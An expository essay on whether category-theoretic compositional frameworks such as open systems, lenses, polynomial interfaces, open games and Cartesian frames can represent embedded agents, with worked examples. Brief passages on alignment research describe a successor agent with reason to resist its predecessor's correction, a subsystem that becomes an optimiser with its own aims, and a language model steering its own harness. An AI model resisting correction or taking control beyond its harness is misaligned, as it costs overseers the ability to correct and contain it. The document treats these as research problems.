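# Whether compositional frameworks can represent embedded and self-referential agents

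## Embedded agents and compositional frameworks: what each assumes

An embedded agent is part of the world it models and acts on. People are embedded agents, and so are programs that make decisions about the world containing the computers they run on. A compositional framework is a formal language for describing a system by its parts and how they connect. Most such frameworks come from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them, and researchers have used them to describe electrical circuits, Markov processes and economic games. It is less clear whether they can describe embedded agents, because a compositional description starts from parts whose boundaries someone has already declared, and an embedded agent doesn't come with declared boundaries.

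### The agent outside its world

Most theories of rational action model the agent and its environment as two functions. The agent maps everything it has observed so far to its next action, and the environment maps the agent's actions to observations, often with a reward. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, picture this agent as Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own brain because it isn't part of the game.

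The mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. It discards programs that disagree with what it has seen and picks the action with the highest expected total reward under those that remain. The environments it considers are computable, but no program can carry out AIXI's own calculation. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" because the agent is made of different and more powerful stuff than its world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, likewise describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist with a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite.

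### The agent inside it

Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, lives in the environment she is trying to improve. She differs from Alexei in four ways. She has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She can reason about and improve herself. And she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. These differences are connected. For instance, if the world is much larger than Emmy, it may contain a second copy of her, making it unclear which outputs in the world count as hers.

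AIXI has difficulty with environments that contain agents like itself. If the environment includes another agent running AIXI, it is not computable, or even approximable from below in the way the theory requires, so it falls outside the set of environments AIXI considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the guarantees for Bayesian agents assume the true environment is in that set, so they don't apply here.

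An obvious repair is to have the agent model its actions and observations as one long sequence, all produced by the same unknown rules. Wyeth and Hutter studied this approach in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit back as reward. They proved that for some sequences of actions the agent never fully learns this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct copies falls to zero. The result is limited because these sequences are uncomputable and an adversary has to choose them; the agent's own policy may never produce one. Rescaling the agent's distribution also partly fixes the problem. The distribution leaves some probability unassigned to allow for the sequence stopping, and once it is rescaled to sum to one, the agent learns every deterministic environment in the relevant class. Removing the line between agent and world therefore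 does not prevent learning altogether, but AIXI loses some of its guarantees.

A model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removes the line between agent and environment more thoroughly, by making the agent only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, since it assumes so little. The same trade-off arises in every framework. Structure makes an agent tractable, but most of the available structure consists of things an embedded agent lacks.

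*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) makes a milder proposal, which keeps histories of actions and observations but removes outside input. Its joint model treats two histories as equivalent when they give the same probabilities for all future actions and observations. Because the model takes no input, it suits a world that contains its agent, but it has no way to substitute a different action and see what would have happened.

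### Four problem areas

Demski and Garrabrant sort the difficulties into four areas, which they regard as faces of a single problem.

The problem in decision theory is to say what it means for Emmy to choose. Alexei can simply take the function from actions to rewards and return the action with the highest reward. Emmy has no such function, because her action is just another fact about the environment. The open problems include logical counterfactuals (what would follow from an action that the agent can prove it will not take) and worlds that contain copies of the agent or reliable predictions of it. For example, it is unclear whether two robots that run the same source code and have had the same experiences should each decide as if it controlled both.

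Embedded world-models are models of the world that fit inside something much smaller than the world. Bayesian reasoning starts with a set of complete hypotheses and rules out those the evidence contradicts. Emmy cannot store even one complete hypothesis, so the truth is never among her hypotheses. She also needs to be uncertain about logic as well as facts, move between coarse and fine descriptions of the same thing, and cope with discovering that her goals refer to things that do not exist.

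Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent successor or turns itself into one. The first agent needs a way to trust reasoning it cannot follow in detail, a problem Demski and Garrabrant call Vingean reflection. The successor needs a way to learn the goals of a predecessor that is inconsistent and easy to manipulate. It should also let its predecessor correct it, even when its goals give it a reason not to.

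Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the agent as a whole. For example, an agent that wants to save the world may set up a part of itself to make money, and that part may produce plans that make money but wreck the world. Such conflicts can arise without anyone intending them, because a search through a rich enough space of possible solutions can turn up one that is itself an optimiser with its own aims.

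### Objects, arrows and function spaces

The mathematics of compositional frameworks starts with categories. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, and each arrow has a source and a target. When one arrow ends where another begins, the two compose into a single arrow, written g∘f for "first f, then g". The grouping of a longer composition doesn't matter, so h∘(g∘f) = (h∘g)∘f. Every object also has an identity arrow, and composing another arrow with it leaves that arrow unchanged. *Introduction to Categories and Categorical Logic* (Abramsky and Tzevelekos, 2011) describes category theory as a generalised theory of functions. The most familiar category has sets as its objects and functions as its arrows.

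Take the set B = {0, 1}. There are exactly four functions from B to B, and one can write each as its pair of values at 0 and at 1:

- 00, which always returns 0
- 11, which always returns 1
- 01, the identity
- 10, which flips the bit

Composing 10 with itself gives 01, since two flips cancel.

The product B × B is the set of pairs of bits, together with one arrow that reads off the first bit and another that reads off the second. Category theory defines a product by the arrows into it. For any two arrows from an object C, one to each factor, there is exactly one arrow from C to the product that gives back the original two when followed by the arrows that read off the members. A function of two arguments is an arrow from a product. For example, "exclusive or", which returns 1 when its two bits differ, is an arrow from B × B to B.

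The function space B^B = {00, 01, 10, 11} is an object whose elements are the functions from B to B. Its evaluation map takes a function and an argument and returns the result, so 10 applied to 1 gives 0. Function spaces also allow currying, which turns a function of two arguments into a function of one argument that returns a function. Currying exclusive or gives a map from B to B^B that sends 0 to 01, which leaves the second bit unchanged, and 1 to 10, which flips it. Higuchi (2025) uses this example in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* to point out that the map never returns 00 or 11.

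B^B is the set of all policies for an agent that sees one bit and answers with one bit. If the agent's internal states are also just 0 and 1, it has only two states to represent four policies, so it can't represent every policy of its own kind. This is already Emmy's problem of size. A category need not have function spaces, so a framework in which agents take other agents as input must first ensure that its category has them. An arrow between sets records only which output goes with which input, so two programs with different code but the same behaviour are the same arrow.

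### Why a compositional description needs interfaces

In the frameworks relevant here, the arrows are often whole systems and the objects are the interfaces where systems join. An interface is the declared set of signals a system can send and receive. Baez (2025) explains this in *Double Categories of Open Systems* using circuits made of resistors. A circuit is a network whose edges carry resistances. Choosing some nodes as terminals makes it an open system, meaning one that can interact with its surroundings. Attaching the terminals of one circuit to those of another produces a larger circuit. The framework requires interfaces from the start because composition is undefined without terminals to specify which nodes to attach.

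*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) sets out the general principles. A system has an interface, which can be described separately from the system. The system and its environment interact only through this interface, so a description of the environment never needs to mention the system's internals. A pattern of connections between interfaces, together with a system for each interface, determines a composite system.

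The first gain is modular design, which lets one replace a part with any other that has the same interface. The second is what Libkind and Myers call compositionality theorems, which derive facts about the whole from facts about the parts and their connections. Libkind and Myers acknowledge that such theorems often give only some of the behaviour of the whole.

Game theory shows how much work it can take to build agents out of agents, because two maximisers together need not make a maximiser. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does best to defect, but a single agent choosing for both would cooperate. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem by redefining a game as an open system that one evaluates relative to a context. The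 context consists of a record of what has happened and a single utility function that stands in for everything still to come. This pair represents each player's surroundings, however complicated, which allows players and games to compose.

According to *Composing games into complex institutions* (2021), any composite of open games is itself a well-formed open game, and software can compile the diagrams directly. The paper also reports that the compositional version removes no formal limitation of classical game theory, broadly construed, so the advance is in representation. Claims about embedded agents deserve the same scrutiny, because a framework may usefully restate a problem in a form that is easier to handle without solving it.

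Baez calls the practice of composing systems by attaching interfaces "an idealization, but a useful one". A clean division into inputs and outputs is more common in engineered systems than in natural ones. It mostly doesn't fit physics, where a system that can affect another can usually be affected by it in return. Frameworks can avoid assuming a direction by using what Baez calls the variable sharing paradigm. This joins two systems by treating a variable of one and a variable of the other as the same variable, so neither system is the sender, but someone must still specify which variables each system exposes.

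A compositional description cannot begin without well-defined channels, and Emmy's first distinguishing feature is that she lacks them. The world as a whole, including Emmy, poses no problem because it is a closed system, which Ghani and colleagues treat as an arrow from the trivial interface to itself. But the mathematics does not specify which part of that world is Emmy. Libkind and Myers deliberately leave such choices to the modeller, arguing that people with different problems need different notions of system. That policy is sensible for engineering, but it leaves one of the main questions for a theory of embedded agency unanswered. Some constructions, such as lenses (pairs of maps that carry signals forward and responses back), take a particular division of the world as given. Cartesian frames, which are tables of an agent's options against its environment's, make it possible to compare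 different divisions of the same world.

### The 2021 summit

The two research communities met in May 2021 at an online summit called "Finding the Right Abstractions". It grew out of exchanges between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant wrote their survey, and the Topos Institute, a centre for applied category theory. Garrabrant, Andrew Critch and David Spivak of Topos organised it, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $50,000 (Spivak 2021, *Cultivating Strategies*). The participants met on six days over three weeks.

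Several of the fourteen talks bear on agents and their boundaries. Garrabrant presented finite factored sets, which recover much of the standard theory of causal inference without taking a list of variables as given. Stuart Armstrong treated generalised models as a category and connected them with Cartesian frames. Sophie Libkind compared machines, which interact by wiring outputs to inputs, with systems that interact by sharing resources. She conjectured that a "thing" is a changing system that interacts with other things mostly as machines do. John Baez argued for modelling organisms and intelligences as open systems. Toby St. Clere Smithe sketched a compositional theory of active inference, an account of how a system perceives and acts. In the abstract of his own talk, listed on Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), Spivak proposed moving attention away from utility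 functions and individual agents altogether.

The other talks ranged further:

- David Jaz Myers on modelling a world in which observers disagree
- Valeria de Paiva on a categorical treatment of problems and their solutions
- Evan Patterson on categorical logic
- John Wentworth on abstraction as the information that stays relevant far away
- Alexander Oldenziel on the geometry of statistical learning
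- Critch on getting the teams behind AI breakthroughs to think about the risks beforehand
- Owen Cotton-Barratt on truthful AI
- Kristjan Korjus on automated contract negotiation

In *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, Joseph Hirsh, a category theorist who served as the summit's recorder, describes informal conversations in which a safety researcher would raise a problem and a category theorist would question its central concept. For example, when someone wanted to control AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe, the reply was to ask whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat. In most of the conversations Hirsh witnessed, he heard no explicit attempt by the category theorists to then offer tools for addressing the underlying concerns. This is one person's impression of conversations he partly overheard, but it carries some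 weight because Hirsh says he sympathised with the category theorists.

Hirsh also guessed at what the tools might look like. Russell's paradox arises if any description may define a set, and one solution was to list the permitted ways of making new sets from old ones. Mathematicians thus replaced a universal assumption with a structure that did the same job. Hirsh thought "agent" and "control" could perhaps be replaced in the same way. His best example was Garrabrant's talk, which makes the division of the world into variables part of the structure. Hirsh suggested a second summit to test whether any of the abstractions would work.

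Some of the same people went on to build tools for AI safety. *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) lists a project by Myers, Libkind, Spivak and others within the research programme Safeguarded AI. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* reports that the programme later cut most of its category theory teams from the main project but kept the double operadic theory of systems. The listed project aims to produce an auditable model of the environment in which an AI system will operate. People outside that environment draw up the model, with declared interfaces, so the work suits compositional methods but mostly doesn't address Emmy's situation.

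### Five tests

Representing an embedded agent can mean describing, from the outside, a world that contains the agent, or it can mean giving the agent itself, within the description, the abilities its situation requires. The first is much easier, and claims to have done the second are often based on having done the first. Five tests help distinguish them.

1. **The boundary is not fixed beforehand.** The framework starts from a world and derives the line between agent and environment, or at least lets the line move. A framework fails if the interface is part of what the modeller supplies and nothing that happens in the world can alter it.

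2. **The agent can hold a model that includes itself.** The model has to sit inside the agent, be small enough to fit there, and cover the agent along with its surroundings. A complete table of the agent's behaviour in the modeller's notebook does not count.

3. **The agent can reason about code.** It can tell apart two programs that give the same outputs from different source code, and use the difference. This matters when another agent can read the code, or when the agent is looking at its own.

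4. **The agent can evaluate actions it will not take.** It reaches sensible verdicts on those actions even when it knows enough about itself to prove that it will not take them. Filling in a table of outcomes from outside is not enough, because the agent needs some way to arrive at the entries.

5. **The agent can reason about and change its own composition.** It can represent the parts it consists of, replace them, build a successor, and have grounds for trusting the result. If only the modeller can rewire the diagram, the framework describes an agent made of parts, and the agent can do nothing about them.

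## Giving the agent an interface, fixed or changing

In most compositional models of an agent, the modeller starts by drawing the boundary that the first test concerns. They list the signals the agent can send and receive, do the same for its surroundings, and join the two. Anyone can do this by hand for a small example. The result fully describes the agent and its world together, but it gives much less information about what the agent itself can represent.

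### Systems with a fixed interface

An open system with a fixed interface has a set S of states, a set O of outputs, a set I of inputs, and two maps. The output map S → O assigns an output to each state. The update map S × I → S gives the next state from the present state and an input. Computer scientists call this a Moore machine, and Niu and Spivak's *Polynomial Functors* (2023) builds a general theory of interaction on it.

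Such a system can be powerful. For example, the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a Moore machine. Its state is the symbol in every cell and the location of the current cell. Its output is the current symbol, and its input is a replacement symbol with an instruction to move left or right. Joining the tape to a suitable control unit with finitely many states gives a machine that can run any program.

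To add randomness, the update map can give a probability distribution over next states instead of a single state. The result is a partially observable Markov process, as *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) points out. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same form for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. It also lists variants in which the process can end or the observation depends on the action just taken. Until the process ends, the same set of actions is available in every state.

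### Lenses

The output map carries information out of a system, and the update map brings a response back in. A lens generalizes this pair of maps. A lens from (A, A′) to (B, B′) consists of a forward map A → B and a backward map A × B′ → A′. An open system is therefore a lens from (S, S) to (O, I).

A lens from (A, A′) to (B, B′) composes with a lens from (B, B′) to (C, C′). The composite's forward map applies the first lens's forward map and then the second's. Its backward map takes an element a of A and a response c′. It applies the first lens's forward map to a to get b, applies the second lens's backward map to b and c′ to get b′, and then applies the first lens's backward map to a and b′ to get a′. Each backward map takes two arguments because its result depends on both the response and the element that went into the forward map.

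The wiring between two systems is a lens too. Suppose an agent has outputs O₁ and inputs I₁, and its world has outputs O₂ and inputs I₂. To join them into a closed system, the modeller supplies a lens from (O₁ × O₂, I₁ × I₂) to the trivial interface (1, 1), where 1 is a set with a single element. The forward map sends every pair of outputs to that element. The backward map amounts to a function O₁ × O₂ → I₁ × I₂, which determines both systems' inputs from their outputs.

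To join two systems, the modeller puts them side by side so that their states form pairs, chooses the wiring, and composes the combined system's lens with the wiring's lens. If s is the current pair of states, the next pair is update(s, wiring(output(s))).

### A thermostat and a room

For example, a thermostat with two states (off and on) can be wired to a room with three (cold, mild and hot). Each system outputs its state, which the other receives as input. The thermostat switches on when it receives "cold", switches off when it receives "hot", and stays as it is when it receives "mild". The room becomes one step warmer when it receives "on", or stays hot if it is already hot. It becomes one step cooler when it receives "off", or stays cold if it is already cold.

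There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of states, and the rules give the next pair for each:

| Present state | Thermostat receives | Room receives | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, cold | cold | off | on, cold |
| on, cold | cold | on | on, mild |
| on, mild | mild | on | on, hot |
| on, hot | hot | on | off, hot |
| off, hot | hot | off | off, mild |
| off, mild | mild | off | off, cold |

The thermostat and the room update at the same time. For example, in the state "on, hot", the thermostat switches off, but the room stays hot for another step because it is still responding to a heater that is on. The closed system cycles through all six states.

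Someone given only the closed system could not find the thermostat in it, because the dynamics fit another division just as well as the one into thermostat and room. The update map takes the six states around a ring. If we number them from 0 to 5 in the order of the table, each state is identified by whether its number is odd or even and by the remainder when that number is divided by three. Every step switches between odd and even and moves the remainder on by one. The ring is therefore also a two-state system next to a three-state system, with no interaction between them.

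The composite contains the agent as a part only because the modeller kept a record of how it was assembled. The wiring also doesn't determine which part is in control, because each part's output is the other's input. This leaves open the question from the 2021 summit of whether the thermostat controls the temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat.

### The context of an open game

The thermostat follows its rules and never compares one setting with another. Open games let a player compare its possible moves. For Ghani and colleagues, each strategy in a game is a lens whose forward map turns an observation in X into a move in Y, and whose backward map passes a result back to whoever acted earlier. The context consists of an observation x and a function k that assigns an outcome in a set R to every move in Y, including those the player won't make. For a player who maximises utility,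 a strategy is a best response when the move it makes on seeing x gives k its largest value. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player's move determines k. If the other player cooperates, k gives 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. *Bayesian open games* (2019) describes the pair (x, k) as precisely the information needed to resolve a game's openness. The modeller or the rest of the diagram supplies k, which leaves open how an agent could work out for itself what its unchosen actions would lead to.

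### Interfaces that change

A fixed interface offers the same inputs whatever the system is doing, and many real systems don't work like that. Spivak (2022), in *Dynamic Interfaces and Arrangements*, gives the examples of a person, who takes in more with open eyes than with closed ones, and a car whose GPS stops receiving in a tunnel. To describe such cases, let I_o be the set of inputs that the system can receive while it shows the output o. The interface is then a polynomial:

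p = Σ y^(I_o), summed over all outputs o in O

The polynomial for an interface has one term for each output, and the term's exponent is the set of inputs available with that output. The letter y is a placeholder. Niu and Spivak's example is a coin jar with a slot. When the slot is open, the jar accepts a penny, a nickel, a dime or a quarter, and when the slot is closed, it accepts nothing. Its interface is y^4 + y^0, or y^4 + 1.

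Substituting the state set S for y gives a set p(S), whose elements each consist of an output o and a function from I_o to S. A system on the interface p is a map from S to p(S). For each state, this map gives the output and the next state for each input the system can receive in that state.

Consider a light sensor that is either open or shut. When open, it can receive "bright" or "dark". When shut, it receives only the tick of a clock. Its interface is y^2 + y. Give it two states, awake and asleep. There are four functions from {bright, dark} to {awake, asleep}, so p(S) has four elements with the output "open". It has two with the output "shut", one for each state the tick might lead to. That makes six elements, which is also what y^2 + y comes to at y = 2. A system chooses one of the six for each of its states, for example:

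- **Awake:** the sensor is open; "bright" leads to awake and "dark" leads to asleep.
- **Asleep:** the sensor is shut; the tick leads to awake.

This sensor shuts after a dark reading, misses one step, and reopens. It needs the tick to reopen. With the interface y^2 + 1, the shut sensor would have no inputs and therefore no next state, so it could never reopen. Niu and Spivak use a term without inputs to describe a machine that halts.

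A fixed interface is the special case in which every output allows the same set I of inputs. Each term is then y^I, and the terms sum to O·y^I. A system on this interface is a map from S to O × S^I. It consists of an output map S → O and a map S → S^I, which is the curried form of an update map S × I → S, so the system is a Moore machine. The thermostat has the interface 2y^3 and the room has 3y^2, and side by side they have 6y^6. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* calls fixed interfaces "simple".

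When interfaces change, the number of joint inputs changes too. Niu and Spivak place a two-state system beside a three-state one, each with its own varying inputs. The combined interface offers one to four pairs of inputs, depending on the two systems' current outputs.

### What a changing interface adds

A modeller could give the light sensor the fixed interface 2y^2 and have it ignore its input while shut. It would go through the same states, but the description would allow another system to send readings that have no effect. Niu and Spivak show the difference with a program that reads a file one character at a time. With a fixed interface, a user can tell the program to continue after it has finished, or send a new request while it is still busy. With a changing interface, the program accepts only the instruction to advance while it is busy. A changing interface helps mostly by ruling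 out combinations that make no sense, since a fixed interface can usually imitate the behaviour.

In this framework, a system's available inputs depend on its output, never directly on its hidden state. Niu and Spivak defend this by arguing that an outsider should be able to detect a change in the available inputs, so the output should show it. This is reasonable for a coin slot but awkward for an agent whose camera has failed without any outward sign. The modeller then has to either treat the failure as visible or say that images still arrive but have no effect.

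A changing interface can also describe one system taking hold of another, which comes closer to Emmy's situation. In an example from Niu and Spivak, a hand and a piece of chalk can each be up or down, and the fingers can press or not. While the chalk is loose, its only input is whether the fingers are pressing it, which they can do only when the hand is at the same height. Once they press, the chalk also receives the hand's height as an input and moves with the hand until the fingers open, and then it falls. The hand gains control of the chalk as the system runs, but the modeller has specified in advance how the chalk behaves when loose and when held, and the hand and the chalk remain separate parts throughout.

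A changing interface therefore only partly passes the first test. The system can move between the outputs in p, each with its own inputs, but the modeller writes p. If the agent is going to lose a limb or gain a new sense, p must already contain the terms for it. Adding polynomials doesn't remove this difficulty. A system with interface p + q can behave like one with interface p at some times and like one with interface q at others, but someone has to supply q. Spivak goes further and lets the arrangement of the parts change with the signals passing through it, which matters for agents that rewire themselves.

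These constructions leave the second test unresolved. The thermostat has two states and the closed system has six, so the thermostat's state can't distinguish all six. An agent with more states could carry more information about its surroundings, but the definition of an open system doesn't mention models, so it provides no criterion for when a state counts as a model of something.

### Passive and active inference

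One could try to fill this gap by giving the agent an internal model to infer the causes of what it observes. Jules Hedges, one of the inventors of open games, considers this approach in a 2024 post for the CyberCat Institute, based on joint work with Toby Smithe. Hedges argues that inference is compositional as long as the agent's predictions stay fixed, but probably not when the agent learns them at the same time.

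The argument starts with conditional probabilities. Let φ give the probability of each y for a given x, and let ψ give the probability of each z for a given y. Chaining them gives the probability of z for a given x. With a prior distribution π over x, Bayes' rule reverses φ, giving the probability of each x once y is known. Hedges writes this inverse as φ†_π. The inverse of the whole chain follows from the inverses of its stages:

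(φ ; ψ)†_π = ψ†_(π;φ) ; φ†_π

Here "φ ; ψ" means "first φ, then ψ", and π;φ is the distribution over y that results from π. The prior travels forward through the chain and the inferences travel back, the same pattern as in a lens.

For example, suppose the chance of rain is 1/4. Rain always makes the ground wet, and without rain the ground is wet one time in three, so the chance of wet ground is 1/2. A detector beeps with probability 3/4 on wet ground and 1/4 on dry ground. After a beep, reversing the detector stage gives a probability of 3/4 that the ground is wet. Reversing the weather stage gives a probability of rain of 1/2 if the ground is wet and 0 if it is dry. The probability of rain after a beep is therefore 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. Applying Bayes' rule to the whole chain at once gives the same answer.

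Exact inverses are often too hard to compute, so practical systems learn approximations. Smithe's method scores each approximation relative to a context, made up of a prior and a function that turns predictions into observations. Hedges notes that this idea comes directly from compositional game theory. If the system trains the stage nearest the observation until it settles, and then trains the stage before it, the result converges to the inverse of the whole chain. Hedges and Smithe conjecture that the system can also train the stages at the same time.

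All this assumes that φ and ψ don't change, which Hedges calls passive inference. In active inference, in one sense of the term, the system learns φ and ψ while it learns to reverse them. But the correct inverse for one stage depends on the current prediction of the stage before. Suppose the weather stage hasn't finished learning and puts the chance of wet ground at 0.9. Given that prediction, the detector stage should respond to a beep with a probability of about 0.96 for wet ground, when the true figure is 0.75, and it passes this error back to the weather stage. Hedges and Smithe conjecture that a system built this way can fail to reach true beliefs even when its environment is stationary. The example shows only how errors can spread, since further training might still correct them.

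If the conjecture is right, it counts against building embedded agents out of separately trained parts. Active inference also treats predictions as commands, so the prediction "my arm will rise" makes the arm rise. An agent whose predictions cause part of what it observes can't easily hold them fixed while it learns. Hedges hopes that the interaction between the parts might be a source of intelligence and creativity, but admits that nothing is yet known about how such systems behave.

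### Fixed interfaces in software agents

Fixed interfaces suit many of today's software agents, because engineers built them from parts with declared connections. A language model agent consists of a model that turns text into text and a program around it, called the harness, that writes the prompts, runs the tools and keeps the records. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) defines the harness as a set of states with two maps. One map gives the prompt for each state. The other takes a state and the model's reply and gives the next state, unless the program halts or runs for ever. This is an open system whose outputs are prompts and whose inputs are the language model's replies.

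O'Connor uses the definition to state exactly what a harness prevents. An ordinary harness rules out some next states, whatever the model replies. For example, it may always add the latest tool result to the conversation and call the model again. O'Connor's alternative is to run each reply as a program that decides what the model will see next. The model can then bring about any next state of the machine, or at least a copy that produces the same prompts. It can also set up any computable harness that uses the same kinds of prompts and replies.

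In tests, six models with no training in this method each solved at least 12 of 32 tasks from a command-line benchmark, though several often ended in errors. The sets of possible prompts and replies stayed the same, so a model can gain almost complete control over the machine's next state without any change to the interface between them.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) weighs the benefits and drawbacks of the same boundary. The separation lets developers start from a model trained on human text, attach tools to it, log what it does and restrict what it can reach. But any information the model needs about its own permissions, memory and stopping rules has to reach it as text, and the model lacks whatever the designers leave out. Small changes to the format of prompts or tool calls can also alter its behaviour, and a poor interface can hide what it is able to do. Finally, a model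 trained on records of other people's actions may be bad at predicting the results of its own.

Changing interfaces appear in this literature too. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) represents an agent's capability as a polynomial p with one term for each action. The exponent of each term is the set of observations the agent can receive after that action. The agent's memory is the state set S, with a map from S to p(S). Banu represents a gene in the same form, with proteins as outputs and regulatory signals as inputs.

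Banu correctly says that the two share only an interface, and that this implies nothing about their mechanisms or how they fail. Fitting the form therefore tells us little about a system, since a gene fits it as well as an agent does. The wiring rules prevent connections between mismatched types, but they don't guarantee that the composed system works well, which Banu leaves to experiment.

An agent with a fixed structure can still learn a lot within its parts. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who keeps to the same routine of observing, deciding, acting and evaluating while discovering that what looked like one disease is really two. The paper's framework describes an agent's architecture by its permitted interfaces, components and connections, and separately describes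 the kinds of knowledge the agent can hold. AIXI is one of the case studies. The paper leaves the interaction between agent and environment to later work, so the framework can't yet show what difference it makes when the environment contains the agent.

In software agents, decisions can also move across the boundary between model and harness while the interface stays the same. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, training on the results of tool use shifts control from the harness into the model. The model learns which tool to choose, when to stop and how to recover from errors, even if the format of the tool calls never changes. O'Connor points out that the reverse is also possible, because any control program that a model writes could instead be a fixed part of the harness. Two systems can thus have the same interface and overall behavior, although the model makes the decisions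 in one and the harness in the other.

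## Deriving the boundary between agent and world: Cartesian frames

The same decision can be described as part of the model or part of the harness, and an interface alone doesn't help compare the two descriptions. Scott Garrabrant designed Cartesian frames for such comparisons. A frame starts with a set of possible worlds and adds a division between agent and environment. Many frames can share the same set of worlds, so a modeller can move the boundary and work out how this changes what the agent can do and know.

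### Options and worlds

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · is a function that maps each pair (a, e) to a world a·e in W. If A and E are finite, the frame can be written as a table with a row for each a, a column for each e and a world in each cell. It looks like a payoff table from game theory, with worlds in place of payoffs.

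Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) describes the elements of A as ways the agent can be, which need not be outputs. An element can be a policy for a whole year, and a world can be a whole history. The definition doesn't mention input or output channels or assume that the agent is an object that persists over time.

A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions that run in opposite directions, g: A → B and h: F → E. They must satisfy

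a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f for every a in A and f in F.

A morphism from C to D lets the agent of C interact with the environment of D. Translating the agent's option forward and looking up the result in D's table must give the same world as translating the environment's option backward and looking up the result in C's table. In the talk slides *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) interprets such a morphism as showing that D's agent is at least as strong as C's.

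Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) state in *Cartesian Frames* that the frames are exactly Chu spaces, which category theorists had studied for decades. None of this mathematics is new, but the interpretation of rows as things an agent can choose is new, as are the questions it suggests.

### The umbrella table

Garrabrant's main example is an agent that either carries an umbrella or doesn't, in an environment that is either rainy or sunny. The four possible worlds are "ur", "us", "nr" and "ns", where "u" means umbrella, "n" no umbrella, "r" rain and "s" sun.

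| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | ur | us |
| **No umbrella** | nr | ns |

A fact about the world is a subset S of W, the set of worlds in which the fact holds. The agent can *ensure* S if some row lies entirely inside S, and it can *prevent* S if some row lies entirely outside S. It *controls* S if it can do both. Here the agent can ensure {ur, us} by carrying the umbrella and prevent it by leaving the umbrella at home, so it controls whether it has an umbrella. It also controls the opposite fact, {nr, ns}, and nothing else.

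This framework describes an agent by what it can control instead of what it outputs. One advantage is that it avoids having to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words, since the speaker can control facts about both.

Observation takes the place of inputs. The agent *observes* S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option that amounts to "a₀ if S holds, a₁ if it doesn't". Precisely, there must be an a such that, for every e, a·e equals a₀·e if a·e is in S and equals a₁·e if it isn't. To observe rain, the fact {ur, nr}, the agent would need a row for "umbrella if it rains, none if it's sunny", with entries ur and ns. The table has no such row. This agent observes only the trivial facts, the empty set and W.

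Now let the agent see the weather before it decides. This adds two conditional policies:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | ur | us |
| **No umbrella** | nr | ns |
| **Umbrella only if it rains** | ur | ns |
| **Umbrella only if it's sunny** | nr | us |

The agent now observes whether it rains, because for any two rows there is a row that copies one of them in the rain and the other in the sun. It can also now ensure or prevent {ur, ns}, the fact that the umbrella matches the weather. Of the six two-world facts, the agent controls four (having an umbrella, matching the weather, and their opposites) and observes the other two (rain and sun).

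The agent that sees the weather is strictly stronger, because there is a morphism from the two-row table to the four-row table but none in the other direction. The existing morphism sends each option and each kind of weather to itself. In the other direction, h would have to send rain to rain and sun to sun, because the worlds record the weather. The row "ur, ns" would then need an identical row in the two-row table, and there isn't one.

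### Why the agent cannot control what it observes

Garrabrant proves that if the environment has at least one option, no agent can both control and observe the same fact, which is why the two lists don't overlap.

Suppose an agent controls S, and pick any column e. Because the agent can prevent S, some option a₀ gives a world outside S in that column. Because it can ensure S, some option a₁ gives a world inside S. If the agent also observed S, it would have an option a that amounts to "a₀ if S holds, a₁ if it doesn't". If a·e were in S, it would have to equal a₀·e, which is outside S. If a·e were outside S, it would have to equal a₁·e, which is inside S. Neither is possible, so the agent cannot observe S.

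For the umbrella, the impossible policy is "leave it at home if I'm carrying it, and carry it if I'm not". Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory for the Alignment Newsletter, compares this policy to the sentence "this sentence is false". An agent can therefore observe only facts that the environment determines, but it can't necessarily observe all of them. In the two-row table, the environment determines the weather, but the agent can't respond to it.

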